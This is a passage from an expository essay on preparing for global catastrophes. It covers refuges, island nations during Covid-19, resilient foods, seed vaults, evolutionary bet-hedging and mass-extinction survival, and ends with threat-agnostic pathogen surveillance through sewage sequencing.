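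No disaster can kill more people than exist, so the formula has to change for the largest disasters, and Hanson considers two ways it might change. In one, everyone is about equally vulnerable, and any event above a certain strength kills the whole population. For wars, this gives roughly a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction each year. Disasters would almost never leave just a few survivors, so Hanson sees little point in preparing for that case.

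In the other version people differ greatly in how well they can resist, because of distance, wealth, health or stored food. The number of deaths *D* in a population *T* is then given by:

1/*D* = 1/*S* + 1/*T*

In Hanson's model, an event with a severity equal to the population kills half of it, and one 99 times as severe kills 99%. To leave only 100 survivors out of 8 billion people, an event's severity would have to be about 80 million times the population. Hanson puts the yearly chance of fewer than 100 survivors at about 1 in 500,000. Halving the number of survivors humanity needs would cut the risk of having too few by about a quarter.

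The version where extinction is likely assumes that nobody could resist, even in a purpose-built refuge. On that assumption, the two versions support Beckstead, because refuges are useless in the first, and in the second, where they help, extinction is very unlikely anyway. But if ordinary people are about equally vulnerable and a refuge could be much tougher, the refuge might prevent most of the extinctions. The case for building one is strongest when existing bunkers, islands and remote peoples would all fail and the refuge would not.

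The probabilities deserve little trust. Hanson notes that deadly earthquakes follow the same curve as wars but are a third as frequent, so the first version implies that an earthquake would wipe out humanity about once in 3,000 years. That rate is above the highest upper bound that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues derived from how long our species has survived, 1 in 14,000 a year. Beckstead points out that the strength of rock limits earthquakes to a magnitude not much above 9.6. Nobody knows where a similar limit for wars might lie.

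### Islands during Covid-19

A whole country can also serve as a refuge. *The Prioritization of Island Nations as Refuges from Extreme Pandemics* (Boyd and Wilson, 2020) ranked 20 island states with more than 250,000 people and no land borders, using nine groups of measures that included location, population and resources. Their follow-up, *Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats* (2021), combined 14 international indices into a score from 0 to 1. Australia scored highest (0.71), followed by New Zealand (0.64) and Iceland (0.58).

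Covid-19 gave these rankings a partial test. Baum and Adams (2022), in *Pandemic Refuges*, compared official figures up to 18 January 2022.

| Place | Cases per 100,000 people | Deaths per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| China | 9 | 0.4 |
| Western Australia | 49 | 0.3 |
| New Zealand | 307 | 1.1 |
| Australia as a whole | 5,590 | 10.6 |
| Iceland | 13,724 | 12.1 |
| Trinidad and Tobago | 7,217 | 228.4 |
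| United States | 19,553 | 254.9 |

The three highest-scoring islands had few deaths, but Trinidad and Tobago, also among the ten best candidates, did almost as badly as the United States. The two places with the fewest recorded cases are not islands. China, where the pandemic began, has the longest land border of any country. Its official count is almost certainly too low, but an independent estimate of about 1,360 cases per 100,000 people is still a small fraction of the American rate.

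During the COVID-19 pandemic, policy seems to have mattered more than being an island. *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026) reports 64.8 excess deaths per 100,000 people on islands and 194.3 elsewhere. Places that tried to keep the virus out or eliminate it had 2.1 fewer deaths per 100,000 than expected in 2020 and 2021, while the others had 166.5 more. The comparison does not isolate the effect of policy, because islands can close their borders more easily. But being an island did not protect Western Samoa in 1918, when its port was open. Influenza killed about a fifth of the people there, according to *Modeling the Impact of Pandemic Influenza on Pacific Islands* (Wilson, Mansoor and colleagues, 2005).

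Western Australia and China both kept trading. Western Australia's economy even grew in 2019–2020, thanks largely to its mines. Baum and Adams call such places "open" refuges and see an advantage in them because, unlike a sealed bunker, they can go on supplying the rest of the world.

Omicron, a much more infectious variant of the virus, showed the limits of this approach. Isolation had given Western Australia time to vaccinate most of its people before it reopened in March 2022. China kept trying to suppress the virus, and a strict lockdown in Shanghai that spring caused food shortages. People would have more reason to tolerate such measures against a deadlier disease, but if it spread as easily as Omicron, only a refuge with no outside contact might keep it out.

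Success against a disease is also weak evidence that a country would withstand other hazards. Jehn and colleagues reviewed 152 documents on nuclear war, asteroids, eruptions, pandemics and the loss of electricity or other infrastructure, and found no country resilient to all of them. Australia did best. It is far from likely nuclear targets in the Northern Hemisphere and grows a lot of food, but it relies on trade, and its alliance with the United States might make it a target. New Zealand's weaknesses include active volcanoes and a lack of heavy industry. These judgements are tentative, because Jehn and colleagues counted a factor as helpful if even one document mentioned it, and they inferred some of the country results themselves.

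### Food without sunlight

At 220 kilograms per person each year, a thousand tonnes of grain would feed the 150 residents of Jebari's refuge for about 30 years. Feeding everyone on Earth for one year would take about 1.8 billion tonnes. Stockpiling can therefore save a small group at little cost, but saving most people through several years of darkness would require producing food during those years.

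*Resilient foods* are foods that people could still produce in such conditions. Jehn and colleagues describe several:

- Seaweed could still grow in parts of the ocean, especially in the Pacific, and might supply a significant share of the world's calories.
- Bacteria fed on methane from natural gas make protein without any light, in factories built for the purpose.
- Fungi can grow on wood.
- Paper mills, biorefineries and breweries could switch to making food.
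- Farmers could plant hardier crops, or move existing ones towards the equator.

Fishing is less promising, since catches would probably fall in most regions, as many did after the eruption of Mount Tambora in 1815.

These foods help only if production grows before the stores run out. Suppose the world has enough stored food for six months of normal consumption, and darkness cuts harvests by 60%. The stores alone would cover the shortfall for ten months. If production of the new foods starts at once and grows steadily, the stores run down more slowly, and producers have 20 months to fill the gap. If governments spend the first six months deciding how to respond, producers have only eight months once they start. Advance planning could therefore be worth more than a somewhat larger reserve. It includes finishing factory designs, securing seed stock for seaweed farmers, and testing whether the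 plans work.

Trade matters as much as technology. After Tambora, imports from Russia averted famine in Europe. If every exporting country banned food exports in a future crisis, people in importing countries could starve even if the world had enough food. In *Where on Earth is safest from global catastrophe?*, David Denkenberger, one of the researchers behind the ten refuge qualities, told Wild that resilience requires investment in "practical preparedness", including coordinated trade.

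Resilient foods do not protect against every kind of famine. If electricity failed instead of sunlight, the protein factories would stop, while smallholders who use little fertiliser or machinery could probably grow as much as before. A country that relied entirely on one of these sources would be exposed to the failure that stops it. Jehn and colleagues also mention the equatorial Andes as a good site for food stores, because they are high above any tsunami and would lose less sunlight than other regions.

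### The Svalbard seed vault

Farmers would need seed suited to whatever climate followed. The Svalbard Global Seed Vault, in a mountain on a Norwegian Arctic island, holds duplicates of more than a million samples from nearly every country, while seed banks elsewhere keep the originals.

Researchers used this backup in 2015, after the Syrian civil war had cut them off from their seed bank near Aleppo. They withdrew samples from Svalbard, grew new plants in Lebanon and Morocco, and later sent fresh seed back to the vault. The vault's designers could prepare for such a loss without predicting the war, because they only needed to expect that some seed bank would be lost.

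The seed vault's builders chose frozen ground partly so that the seeds would stay cold if the refrigeration failed. In 2016, during unusually warm and wet weather, water ran into the entrance tunnel and froze. It did not reach the seeds, and Norway has since waterproofed the tunnel. But the episode showed that warming could threaten both the world's crops and the site that protects their seeds, which would be a common-cause failure. Survivors would also have to reach the Arctic, so smaller collections close to farmland might be more useful in the first years after a catastrophe.

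### What survivors would need

Estimates of the smallest population that could recover start at around 100. Jebari gives a minimum of 80, and Hanson assumes 100 people living close together, partly because groups of about 70 seem to have settled both Polynesia and the Americas. This evidence is biased towards groups that survived, since those that died out left no descendants for geneticists to study. Hanson thinks recovery might take many thousands of people if the survivors were scattered and unable to find one another.

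Dividing people among several refuges need not greatly reduce the chance that some survive. Suppose a group of 1,000 has a 10% chance of lasting and a group of 100 has a 1% chance. If the 1,000 people are split into ten groups of 100, the chance that at least one group lasts is 9.6%. A single fire or epidemic is also less likely to kill everyone. But if groups below some minimum size always fail, dividing people too finely would leave no group able to last.

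Jebari and Hanson disagree about what a refuge should contain. Jebari wants solar panels, equipment for growing food, compact factories and as much scientific knowledge as possible, so that survivors can rebuild industry quickly. Hanson expects the machines to break and the books to be of little use, because 100 people cannot run an industrial economy and perhaps not even a farming one. He would rather fill the refuge with real hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers, along with the tools they know. On this view, their descendants would move again from hunting to farming to industry, and return to today's population and productivity within about 20,000 years.

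Hanson's plan seems better for the first generation, but it gives up a lot of knowledge that would be easy to keep. Even a small farming village could use the knowledge that germs cause disease. A refuge could hold both farmers and a library, provided each generation taught the next to read.

People have already extracted most of the coal and oil that is easy to reach, and Jebari thinks this could make a second industrial revolution very difficult. Hanson thinks the shortage would matter little because economic growth does not seem to depend much on natural resources. That may be true of modern countries, which can import what they lack, but survivors would have nobody to trade with. Metals should be less of a problem, since most catastrophes would leave ruined cities full of them.

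### A model of collapse and recovery

Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026), in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, simulate ten possible futures over 1,000 years. In each, a civilisation uses up a stock of resources at a steady rate. It collapses when the stock runs out or when a random disaster strikes. It then lies dormant for a set number of years and restarts with a fraction of its original resources.

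In one of the futures, "Living with the Land", the civilisation starts with 600 units of resources and uses 2.5 a year, so it collapses after 240 years. It lies dormant for 100 years, then restarts with 60 units, which last only 24 years. The dormancy and restart then repeat, so the civilisation is active for just 38% of the millennium.

Across the ten futures, the active share ranges from 38% to 100%, and seven futures collapse in all 200 runs. Blanco and colleagues find that the rate of resource use and the fraction of resources restored after a collapse usually matter most. In "Living with the Land", restoring 80% of resources instead of 10% would raise the active share to about 70%. By the same calculation, cutting the dormant period from 100 years to 5 would raise it to about 86%, so in some futures the speed of recovery matters even more. In "Sword of Damocles", where there is a 1 in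 200 chance of a random disaster each year, preventing disasters helps most.

Blanco and colleagues chose most of these values to fit the story of each future, and say that the values governing recovery do not come from observation. The model also provides almost no evidence about how much saving knowledge would help, because it counts a civilisation as active whenever it has resources, however little technology it has kept. The share of technology that survives a collapse therefore barely affects the results. The researchers suggest that seed vaults and "recovery kits" of essential knowledge would increase the fraction restored, but this is an assumption about what that number represents.

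The model's most important assumption for existential risk is that every civilisation recovers after its dormant period. The simulated survivors never die out or remain hunter-gatherers permanently, so the model cannot estimate the probability of either outcome or how much a refuge would reduce that probability.

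## What evolution shows about surviving rare shocks

Blanco and colleagues had to assume how civilisations recover, because nobody has seen an industrial civilisation collapse and recover. Biologists have far more evidence about survival without foresight, since living things have come through droughts, floods and asteroid impacts for hundreds of millions of years. Natural selection seems to produce reserves against shocks that recur often enough for it to act on them. Lineages have survived the rarest and worst shocks much more because of traits they happened to have for other reasons.

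### Seeds that wait

A desert plant's seeds can germinate this year or stay dormant in the soil. A seed that sprouts before a drought dies without leaving offspring, and seeds cannot detect a coming drought. In 1966 the biologist Dan Cohen worked out what share of the seeds should germinate. Law and Xue (2023) give a simple version of Cohen's model in *Internal cues for optimizing reproduction in a varying environment*.

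Suppose each germinated seed yields 10 new seeds in a good year and none in a bad one, 90% of dormant seeds survive each year, and half of all years are bad. If every seed germinates, the population's yearly growth factor averages 5, the highest average any strategy can achieve, but the plants die out in the first bad year.

The ordinary average is misleading here because each year's growth multiplies what the previous year left. The *geometric mean* allows for this. To calculate it, multiply the growth factors of *n* years together and take the *n*th root. A single zero makes the whole result zero. If a share *q* of seeds germinates, a fraction *V* of dormant seeds survives, a germinated seed yields *Y* seeds in a good year and none in a bad one, and a fraction *p* of years are good, the geometric mean is:

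long-run growth factor = [(1 − *q*)*V* + *qY*]^*p* × [(1 − *q*)*V*]^(1 − *p*)

This is highest when:

*q* = (*pY* − *V*) ÷ (*Y* − *V*)

In the example, that is (5 − 0.9) ÷ (10 − 0.9), or 45%.

| Share of seeds germinating | Growth factor, good year | Growth factor, bad year | Ordinary average | Long-run growth per year | Bad years in a row that would reduce 1,000 seeds to less than one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
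| 0% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | −10% | 66 |
| 20% | 2.72 | 0.72 | 1.72 | +40% | 22 |
| 45% | 5.00 | 0.50 | 2.75 | +57% | 10 |
| 70% | 7.27 | 0.27 | 3.77 | +40% | 6 |
| 90% | 9.09 | 0.09 | 4.59 | −10% | 3 |
| 100% | 10.00 | 0 | 5.00 | Extinction | 1 |

Germinating 45% of the seeds is an example of *bet-hedging*, which means giving up some average success to reduce variation, and so doing better over many generations. The plant averages 2.75 instead of 5, but its numbers grow by about 57% a year in the long run. A plant that germinates 90% of its seeds has a much higher average but slowly dies out.

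A plant that germinates 20% of its seeds has almost the same long-run growth as one that germinates 70%, but the last column shows that it can withstand 21 bad years in a row, while the other can withstand only five. In 1956 John Kelly derived a similar rule for maximizing long-run growth when dividing a stake among the horses in a race. Tal and Tran (2020) note in *Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited* that many gamblers consider this rule too risky and deviate from it to reduce the swings in their wealth. Someone who is unsure of the odds and could not recover from ruin should hold a larger reserve than the growth formula recommends.

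Real organisms seem to hedge in this way. Law and Xue report that desert plants germinate a smaller share of their seeds in places where conditions vary more. Some bacteria in a growing population randomly become dormant, which lets them survive an antibiotic that kills the rest. *The evolutionary emergence of stochastic phenotype switching in bacteria* describes a laboratory experiment by Beaumont and colleagues in which two strains that switched randomly between forms arose by mutation and spread, though they were rare at first. The experimenters had repeatedly favoured new forms and cut the population to a small number, so the conditions were unusually favourable to switching. Tal and Tran warn that in the wild it is hard to tell hedging from a mixture of genetically different individuals, each suited to different conditions.

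### Why selection builds so little against rare disasters

Rearranging Cohen's formula gives the best share of seeds to keep dormant:

dormant share = frequency of bad years × *Y* ÷ (*Y* − *V*)

With the yields in the example, the best share of seeds to hold in reserve is about 1.1 times the frequency of bad years. If one year in a thousand is bad, that is only about 0.1% of the seeds. Selection therefore builds reserves in proportion to how often disasters have struck, even though each disaster would kill every seed outside the reserve.

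A reserve of 0.1% dormant seeds is enough for a large population if bad years come one at a time. A bad year leaves about one seed in a thousand, and three good years restore the population. But a population of 500 seeds would have about a 60% chance of having no surviving dormant seeds after a bad year. Two bad years in a row would leave only one seed in a million, because nearly all the survivors of the first would germinate in the second.

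Competition prevents larger reserves from lasting. In a century without a bad year, a lineage that kept 0.1% of its seeds dormant would grow about 12,600 times as much as one that kept 10%. Selection may not preserve a defence that is never used, and some bacteria lose the ability to form spores.

Chance can also eliminate a useful trait from a small population before the disaster comes. *The evolution of bet-hedging adaptations to rare scenarios* (2007) gives approximate conditions for selection to favour hedging by odds of 100 to 1. The population size multiplied by the chance of the event per generation must be greater than 10, and hedging must help enough when the event comes. The population must therefore exceed 10,000 for an event that occurs once in a thousand generations, and 10 million for one that occurs once in a million. Cohen's formula would justify keeping about one seed in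 5 million in reserve against asteroids at least five kilometres across, which strike about once in 6 million years.

Selection can also produce a defence that is too specific. Haaland and Botero (2019), in *Alternative responses to rare selection events are differentially vulnerable*, simulated birds that nest in reeds beside a river. Predators take more chicks from higher nests, and floods destroy every nest below 40% of the reeds' height. When floods hit the whole population and were frequent enough, the birds evolved to nest just above the flood line. When floods reached only some of the nests, the birds evolved to nest on the ground, because the surviving nests made up for the lost ones. Even when floods hit the whole population, ground-nesting birds could take over during long gaps between floods, and many of these populations died out when the next flood came.

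Haaland and Botero then raised the flood level from 40% to 50% of the height of the reeds. The birds that had evolved to nest above the old level became highly vulnerable to extinction, although more frequent floods of the old height did them no harm. Japan's seawalls failed in the same way in 2011. In another version of the simulation, flood heights had always varied, and the birds evolved to nest a little higher. This gave them some margin for error, but they lost more chicks to predators.

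### What a warning is worth

A plant could grow faster if it had some sign of what the coming year would be like. *Entropy* measures how uncertain the year is. If good years have probability *p*, the entropy in bits is:

*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

The entropy of next year's conditions is one bit if good and bad years are equally likely, and zero if the next year is certain. Bergstrom and Lachmann show in *The fitness value of information* that, in the simplest case, perfect foresight doubles a lineage's growth factor once for each bit of entropy. Suppose an animal must develop a form suited to wet years or one suited to dry years, the two are equally likely, and the wrong form is fatal. Without a warning, the best a lineage can do is produce half of each and lose half its young every year. With perfect foresight it loses none, so its growth factor doubles.

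Most warnings are less reliable. The value of a partial cue is its *mutual information* with the environment, the average amount by which it reduces the entropy. If good and bad years are equally likely and a forecast is right 80% of the time, the forecast reduces the entropy from 1 bit to 0.72 bits. It is therefore worth 0.28 bits, which raises the growth factor by about 21%.

In the seed example, a plant with this forecast should germinate 78% of its seeds when the forecast is good and 12% when it is bad. This raises its long-run growth from 57% to 91% a year. It keeps 22% of its seeds dormant even after a good forecast because, if it germinated them all, its line would die out the first time a bad year followed a good forecast, on average after ten years. The best share to keep dormant is always about 1.1 times the chance of a bad year given the forecast, so it falls to zero only if a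 forecast of a good year is never wrong. *Evolution of Stress Response in the Face of Unreliable Environmental Signals* makes the related point that unreliable signals of danger can favour organisms that respond only some of the time.

The exact results depend on strong assumptions. Rivoire and Leibler (2010), in *The Value of Information for Populations in Varying Environments*, identify three: individuals have no memory, they all receive the same cue, and only those perfectly suited to the environment survive. The simple calculation also assumes that obtaining the cue uses no resources, the probabilities never change, and the population has many generations in which to benefit.

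Seeds violate the assumption about survival because dormant seeds also survive good years. A plant with perfect foresight would multiply by 10 in good years and by 0.9 in bad ones, for a geometric mean of 3. That is 1.91 times the growth factor without foresight, slightly less than the doubling that one bit would give. Bergstrom and Lachmann prove that the value of a shared cue cannot exceed the entropy in such cases. A cue's value equals its mutual information only if the organism hedges both with and without the cue, and the cue has no value if it never changes what the organism does.

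A cue helps a population more when its members sense it separately. Suppose each seed senses the coming year for itself, is right 80% of the time, and makes mistakes independently of the others. If every seed follows its own cue, 80% germinate in a good year and 20% in a bad one. The population then grows by 143% a year, compared with 91% when all the seeds share one forecast. Kobayashi and Sughiyama (2019), in *Fitness Gain of Individually Sensed Information by Cells*, find that individually sensed cues are always worth more on average than their mutual information, because selection favours the individuals that happened to read the signal correctly. Before Covid-19, Britain's planners were more like seeds with a shared forecast, since they all prepared for influenza. Several independent forecasts would have protected the country better only if different organisations had been free to act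 on them.

An organism can also use memory as a cue. Law and Xue simulate bad years that come in runs of about five. Seeds whose chance of germinating depends on their age do better than seeds with a fixed chance, because a seed that has waited several years is more likely to emerge after the run has ended. These seeds need no sensor, but the method works only if disasters follow a pattern rather than occurring independently each year.

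Foresight appears to be worth very little against rare disasters. If bad years come once in a thousand, the entropy is only 0.011 bits, and perfect foresight would raise the seeds' growth factor by about 0.8%. This is mainly because the model uses a measure of success under which three good years can make up for the loss of 99.9% of the population. That measure would be a poor guide for a species that might not recover, or for anyone who cares about the individuals.

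The information result also does not help value warnings about an unforeseeable hazard, because the entropy calculation includes only disasters that someone has listed.

### When faster growth does not mean better survival

Okabe, Yoshimura and Ito (2025), in *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability*, question whether the geometric mean is the right measure of long-term success. The formula allows a population to shrink to a thousandth of an individual and then recover. Their simulations use whole individuals, so a population that reaches zero cannot recover.

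In one experiment, populations of 100 had the same geometric mean growth factor, 0.775, so they all shrank by 22.5% per generation in the long run. In some, the growth factor was almost constant, varying only between 0.8 and 0.75. In others, it switched randomly between 0.5 and 1.2. After 15 generations, more of the variable populations were still alive. A steady decline leads reliably to extinction, but a variable population may have a run of good luck that delays it.

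Okabe and colleagues also revisited a textbook example of bet-hedging. A specialist with a growth factor of 0.6 in one kind of year and 1.0 in the other competed with a hedger at about 0.8 in both. The hedger had the higher geometric mean and survived better for the first 30 generations, but after about 40 the specialist was ahead. Confirming the reversal required a million simulated populations, because almost all of them were extinct by then and the differences were extremely small.

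The case for reserves still holds despite these results. In both examples every population was heading for extinction, and a gamble may be a doomed population's only chance of survival. Cohen's plant population grows by 57% a year, so it has much more to lose from a gamble. Okabe and colleagues simulated animals that could divide their young between a safe habitat and a better but riskier one. Survival was highest when the animals used both, as the geometric mean predicts, but the best division depended on how many generations the simulation ran.

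Tal and Tran reach a more favourable conclusion about the growth formula. They model two lineages that compete over a limited time and can go extinct. When the risk of extinction is low, the strategy with the highest long-run growth is the one that neither lineage can improve on. This supports using the formula to predict what evolution produces, since evolution favours lineages that outgrow their rivals. Humanity has no rival species to outgrow, so it can give up more growth for safety. *A new long-term measure of sustainable growth under uncertainty* proposes a measure that suits humanity better, the probability of falling below a critical size.

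### What protected animals in mass extinctions

Mass extinctions are a better analogy for global catastrophes than droughts are, because they affected the whole planet and came too rarely for species to evolve adaptations to them. Many of the victims left fossils, so palaeontologists can compare them with the survivors.

In ordinary times, living in many places was the best protection against extinction for a group of marine animals. *Reduced strength and increased variability of extinction selectivity during mass extinctions* (Monarrez, Heim and Payne, 2023) covers 6,562 genera (groups of closely related species) from five classes of animals that lived on or in the seabed. Outside the mass extinctions, genera with a narrow geographic range were much more likely to die out in all five classes. During the five great mass extinctions, the advantage of a wide range was weaker in every class,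 and in three it was no longer statistically significant.

The obvious explanation is that a wide geographic range protects a genus against local disasters. A genus that lives on several coasts can survive losing one, but it has no refuge if the chemistry of the whole ocean changes. Backups in separate buildings are likewise vulnerable to a disaster that hits all the buildings at once.

The statistical evidence is less uniform than this explanation suggests. The best-supported models included a different effect of geographic range during mass extinctions only for bivalves (clams and their relatives) and gastropods (snails and their relatives). For trilobites and the two classes of brachiopods, the best models kept the effect constant. A wide range may therefore still have helped somewhat during mass extinctions. In their review *Selectivity of mass extinctions* (2023), Payne, Al Aswad and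 colleagues conclude that it did in at least some of these events, though much less than in ordinary times.

If some other trait had protected animals in every mass extinction, it should be possible to predict the victims of one from data on another. Foster, Allen and colleagues tested this in *How predictable are mass extinction events?* (2023), using the end-Permian, end-Triassic and end-Cretaceous extinctions, about 252, 200 and 66 million years ago. For each event, they described between 635 and 1,358 marine genera by nine traits, such as how the animals fed, whether they could move, what their shells were made of, and how widespread they were. They then used a machine-learning model to look for combinations of traits that separated the victims from the survivors.

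The model's score is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen genus that died out a higher risk than a randomly chosen survivor. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking would score 1. When Foster and colleagues trained the model on most of the genera from one event and tested it on the rest, it scored between 0.72 and 0.80. When they trained it on one event and tested it on another, four of the six combinations scored only 0.53 to 0.61.

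The other two combinations, both of which involved predicting the end-Permian victims, scored 0.69 and 0.70. They succeeded because a few kinds of animal that did badly in all three events made up much of the end-Permian fauna. Some vulnerability therefore carries over from one catastrophe to the next. But only six of the 31 trait combinations present before all three extinctions consistently raised or consistently lowered the risk.

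Extinctions with similar causes did not have similar victims either. Huge volcanic eruptions probably caused both the end-Permian and end-Triassic extinctions, while most researchers attribute the end-Cretaceous one to an asteroid. Foster and colleagues found no special resemblance between the two volcanic events. One reason may be that new predators and new kinds of plankton evolved between the extinctions, so even an identical shock would have struck different marine life. The low scores therefore do not show how much of the difference came from the disasters themselves.

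Researchers can better explain which animals died out when they know how a disaster changed the environment. Payne and colleagues describe a model that compares the oxygen available in seawater with the oxygen an animal needs at a given temperature. Combined with reconstructions of the ancient climate, such models can explain a substantial part of the pattern of losses in at least some mass extinctions. At the end of the Permian, for example, the losses were worst among animals with heavy shells and simple respiratory systems. At the end of the Cretaceous, animals thought to be more sensitive to acidic water survived better. Knowing the mechanism would therefore have made it easier to predict which animals would die out, but people preparing for an unforeseeable hazard don't have that knowledge.

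### Traits that happened to help

In all three extinctions that Foster and colleagues studied, animals that lived partly or wholly buried in the seabed tended to survive, while those that swam in open water or stood upright on the bottom tended to die out. Burrowing has everyday benefits, such as hiding from predators, that are enough to explain why it evolved, so the protection it gave in mass extinctions was accidental.

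Diet was a weaker predictor of survival, and a poor one overall, although animals that filtered food from the water, hunted, or relied on symbiotic partners for food did worse in all three events. Animals that eat detritus, the dead material on the seabed, plausibly have an advantage because their food lasts for a time after sunlight fails and plankton stop growing. However, Foster and colleagues do not identify detritus feeders as consistent survivors, so this remains a reasonable guess.

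Dormancy may have helped in the same way. Seeds that can wait out a drought may also wait out months of darkness, whatever the cause. The study does not test this idea, because dormancy was not among its nine traits and it did not include plants. *A branching process model for dormancy and seed banks in randomly fluctuating environments* suggests caution about how far selection would favour dormancy. In that model, keeping some offspring dormant in good times is most beneficial when conditions change moderately often. When conditions rarely change, organisms that become dormant only after conditions worsen do comparatively well, though enough of them must survive the initial change.

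Societies also have capacities built for ordinary reasons that would help in a catastrophe, such as breweries and paper mills that could switch to making food. Their everyday value keeps them funded through centuries without a disaster, which gives them an advantage over a dedicated reserve. Unlike evolution, people can also search their existing capacities for ones that would help against many kinds of harm, and protect those from being cut. The fossil record suggests that such a search would find some useful capacities, but that many capacities helpful in one catastrophe would be useless or harmful in another.

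### Lineages, individuals and survivors

A species can succeed in evolution even if it loses almost all its members. A plant that keeps the best reserve of seeds for a once-in-a-thousand-years drought still loses 99.9% of its seeds when the drought comes. The same rate of loss among 8 billion people would leave 8 million alive. Palaeontologists count a genus as a survivor if any of its members appear after an extinction event, even if nearly all of them died.

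The lineages alive today also give an exaggerated impression of resilience. Suppose five disasters each killed 70% of lineages at random. Of 10,000 lineages, about 24 would survive all five, and a biologist who studied only those 24 might credit their survival to traits they happened to share. Foster and colleagues reduce this problem by comparing victims with survivors of the same event, but they cannot remove it, because some animals left no fossils and the study excludes genera with fewer than three recorded finds.

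Life has survived every mass extinction partly because it consisted of a vast number of lineages that lived in different ways. At the end of the Permian, 74% of the genera in the study disappeared, and the descendants of the others repopulated the oceans over millions of years. Humanity is a single species, and most of its members depend on the same few crops and the same trade and electricity networks. It could gain some of this protection by maintaining communities that live in different ways, but a shock that only one community could withstand would still kill everyone else.

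## Detecting and answering a threat nobody has identified

People can often still act after a disaster has started, so besides predicting hazards and holding reserves, they can watch for early signs of harm and respond with tools that work against many causes. *Threat-agnostic detection* means monitoring for signs of harm or abnormal growth without a list of known threats.

This approach suits pandemics better than most other catastrophes. A new disease starts with a few people, leaves traces that laboratories can find, and usually takes weeks or months to spread around the world.

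### A test for the wrong virus

Most disease tests look for one pathogen chosen in advance. In 2026 this delayed the response to an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a laboratory ran the first samples on 30 April using GeneXpert, the machine at the centre of the country's Ebola surveillance. These tested negative, as did more samples about two weeks later. Officials then sent samples to Kinshasa for specialised tests, which found Ebola, and declared an outbreak on 15 May. According to MSF Access' *The diagnostic blind spot in the 2026 Bundibugyo Ebola disease outbreak* (2026), the GeneXpert test detects only the virus species that most earlier responses dealt with. A different species, Bundibugyo virus, caused this outbreak.

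By 6 October the country had recorded 8,728 confirmed cases and 4,205 deaths (WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026)). The test explains only about two weeks of the delay in detection. The outbreak may have begun months before officials declared it, according to allAfrica's *Congo's Ebola Epidemic May Have Gone Undetected for Months* (2026). Scientists had known of the virus since 2007, so it was not unforeseeable.

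Sewage monitoring mostly relies on lists too. *Progress and Expansion of the National Wastewater Surveillance System, United States, 2020–2024* (Mark-Carew, Bias and colleagues, 2026) describes a network run by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) that had 1,871 sites in 2024 and covered about 45% of Americans. Its laboratories mainly use PCR, a cheap and sensitive method that copies a genetic sequence until there is enough to measure, but somebody has to choose the sequence first. By the end of 2024 the network accepted results for 31 targets. The number of sites testing for H5 bird flu rose from 25 to 551 that year, in response to an outbreak in dairy cattle.

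### Reading everything in the sample

*Untargeted sequencing*, also called metagenomic sequencing, reads whatever genetic material a sample contains. For sewage, the procedure is roughly this:

1. A machine at the treatment plant draws small amounts of incoming sewage over 24 hours and mixes them.
2. Technicians concentrate the sample, usually in a way that favours viruses over bacteria, and extract the DNA or RNA.
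3. They convert any RNA to DNA, and a sequencer reads up to billions of fragments, most of them 100 to 300 genetic letters long.
4. Software compares the fragments with known genomes and flags suspicious ones.
5. Experts check the flagged fragments and, if necessary, warn a health department.

Software can flag a fragment for several reasons, and each has a blind spot.

| Reason for the flag | What the software looks for | What it could miss |
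|---|---|---|
| Known pathogen | A match with a genome in a database | Anything missing from the database |
| Known family | A partial match, often in the protein that the fragment encodes | A virus with no known relatives |
| Signs of engineering | Sequences joined together that do not occur together in nature | Natural pathogens and subtle alterations |
| Exponential growth | Any sequence that makes up a rapidly rising share of the sample | Slow growth, or a pathogen too rare to count |
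| Unusual sequence | Fragments unlike those that an AI model has learned to expect | A dangerous virus that resembles harmless ones |

Only the growth method needs neither a reference genome nor an idea of what a threat would look like. *A Global Nucleic Acid Observatory for Biodefense and Planetary Health* (Nucleic Acid Observatory Consortium, 2021) proposed using it at sites around the world. Software would count every sequence of about 30 to 40 letters in each new sample and test whether any of the counts had begun to grow exponentially. The counts for sequences from a spreading virus would rise together, so analysts could join the overlapping sequences and reconstruct part of its genome. Laboratories could then make a PCR test for the virus and check stored samples to find out when it arrived.

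An unfamiliar genetic sequence in sewage is weak evidence of a threat, because sewage is full of organisms that nobody has described. *METAGENE-1* (Liu, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI model trained on 1.5 trillion genetic letters from American sewage. Standard software could not match 41% of the fragments to anything known, and only 2% matched viruses. In a first test, the model did well at picking out sequences unlike its training data, but investigators would still need other evidence that an unusual fragment is dangerous.

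Samples can come from nasal swabs and air as well as sewage. In *Scaling a robust approach to pathogen early warning*, the non-profit SecureBio describes the sewage network it runs with partners. It also collects nasal swabs from volunteers in Boston and sequences them in pools. By March 2026 it had more than 16,000 swabs, which contained four strains of coronavirus other than the one behind Covid-19 and yielded nearly complete genomes for many viruses. Air samples could be sequenced too. The consortium notes that older systems for detecting airborne weapons look only for listed agents, but that operators could add untargeted sequencing.

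Hospitals can also sequence samples from patients. Cooke's *Preparing for the unknown* reports that doctors in Britain have begun to do this for travellers who return with a fever. Sequencing patients' samples would probably have been more useful than sewage monitoring in eastern Congo, where few homes have a sewer connection.

### How much sequencing is enough?

The consortium expected a complete observatory to detect any spreading biological agent within days or weeks. It estimated the cost for the United States at $5–15 billion a year, or $700 million for a pilot covering ports of entry and major river basins. Later measurements suggest that speed and cost depend heavily on the virus and the sewer.

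*Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses* (Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues, *The Lancet Microbe*, 2025) used 481 samples from four earlier studies to compare the amount of each of 11 viruses in sewage with the number of people infected at the time. It then estimated how much weekly sequencing a site would need to collect 100 fragments of a virus before a given share of the population had caught it. The table gives the yearly cost per site for viruses that behave like norovirus, a stomach bug, and like SARS-CoV-2, which causes Covid-19.

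| Origin of the sewage data | Norovirus, by 1% infected | Norovirus, by 0.01% | SARS-CoV-2, by 1% | SARS-CoV-2, by 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southern California | $52,200 | $141,000 | $271,000 | $7.87 million |
| Northern California | $86,800 | $144,000 | $144,000 | $1.98 million |
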